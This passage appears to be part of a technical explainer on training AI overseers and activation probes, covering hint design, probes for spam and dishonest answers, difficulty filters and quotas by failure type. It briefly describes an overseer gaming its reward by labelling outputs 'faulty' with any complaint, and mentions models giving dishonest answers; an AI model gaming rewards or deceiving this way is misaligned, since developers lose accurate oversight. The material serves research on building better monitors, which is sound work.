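The middle row is ordinary rejection sampling, which discards failed attempts. Repairing them gave better results, but the SPLICE set was also more than twice as large as the rejection-sampled one, so some of the gain may come from quantity. A failed attempt here is a single try that went wrong, which doesn't mean the model could never solve the problem.

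Hints for overseers need more care because an overseer has few possible verdicts. If the hint reveals that an output is faulty, the overseer can write any complaint, answer "faulty" and receive the full reward. The shortcuts in DeepSeek-GRM's hinted judgements were a version of this problem.

A safer hint would show where to look for the fault without giving the verdict. For the faulty summing function, the hint could be to count how many numbers the loop adds when *n* is 3. A tutor that knows the real fault could then check that the overseer named it in the explanation. Developers know the location when they planted the fault themselves. For natural faults, they would first need to confirm the label, as in the SWE-Gym audit.

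Supervised training without such explanations may do little. Qin and colleagues trained JURIST to imitate the correct choice in all 442 comparisons they built from the stronger models' programs. It then scored 65.9% on hard problems, about the same as the 67.2% after its initial supervised training. Using data from the same stronger models to set the training weights worked better.

### Training on a handful of real failures

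Some failures are so rare that a developer has only a few examples of them. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, published by FAR.AI, the probes had one to ten examples of spam, and adding the large set of ordinary emails raised recall at a 1% false alarm rate by 9.3 percentage points. In a second task, the probes detected dishonest answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and adding 340 honest answers raised recall by 3.4 points.

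Most of the probes used a weighted loss that gave the two classes equal total weight. One spam email could therefore count as much as 1,750 ordinary ones, and the probe could not do well by labeling every email ordinary. The many ordinary emails probably helped the probe learn which differences between emails are unrelated to spam. The benefit on spam nearly disappeared once the probe had 50 to 150 spam examples.

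These results are a reason not to apply a difficulty filter to a probe's training data. In the worked example, even the mildest filter removes two-thirds of the sound outputs because the overseer has mastered them. A probe could have used those outputs, and dropping them would save little because training a probe needs no rollouts.

Synthetic examples also helped up to a point. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of examples this way raised recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number by a factor of 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's writing style. Some of the generated emails were also nearly identical.

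Spam is an easy concept for modern language models, but a model may struggle to write varied examples of a failure that is new or at the edge of its abilities.

### Quotas for each failure type

With a quota, the developer would apply the difficulty filter within each failure type but keep a minimum number of examples of each. If the filter left only 15 of the 200 subtle faults and the minimum were 50, the developer would restore 35 of the dropped ones. If it left one or two of 20 deletion commands that the overseer already judged correctly almost every time, the developer could restore all the dropped ones, which would add fewer than 160 rollouts per pass.

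The restored deletion commands would let training correct the overseer if it began to miss them. The restored subtle faults would help less at first because, at a pass rate of 0.01, only about four of the 50 would produce mixed results on a given pass through the data. A quota keeps these faults available until the overseer improves, but before then they would have little effect without hints or supervised training.

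The right minimum depends on how much training on one type helps with another. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. Instruction-following covers six, each with its own failure, such as refusing without a good reason, contradicting a document or embellishing a story.

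| Concept | Samples of the same kind needed for half the possible gain | Share of the gain from other kinds alone | AUC on other kinds after training on one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 11 | about 67% | 0.80 |

A probe needed roughly the same small number of relevant samples for each concept, but the concepts differed in how well one kind of sample could replace another. For high-stakes situations, almost any kind would work, so quotas would add little. For instructions, a mixed training set had to be about five times as large to be as useful as a set of the relevant kind. The concepts ranked in the same order in real conversations, though transfer between kinds was weaker than in the synthetic data.

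A developer could therefore train an overseer on one failure type at a time, test it on the others, and set the highest minimums for types that gain little from training on other types. In the MOOD experiment, insecure code would have qualified for a high minimum, because training on six other failure types barely helped. Checkervarty's figures are only a rough guide to how high a minimum should be, because they describe supervised probes rather than judges trained with GRPO and give the number of samples needed for only half the gain.

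No study discussed here has combined quotas by failure type with a difficulty filter when training an overseer. Vysogorets and colleagues tested their quotas on image classes. The closest experiment on an overseer is JURIST's domain filter, which also controlled how many items from each group remained. It reached its target mix by randomly deleting 57% of the training set, and it performed worse than no filter. A quota that only sets minimums would avoid those deletions, but the developer must know the failure types in advance. For types nobody has identified, detectors of unfamiliar input may be the only safeguard.
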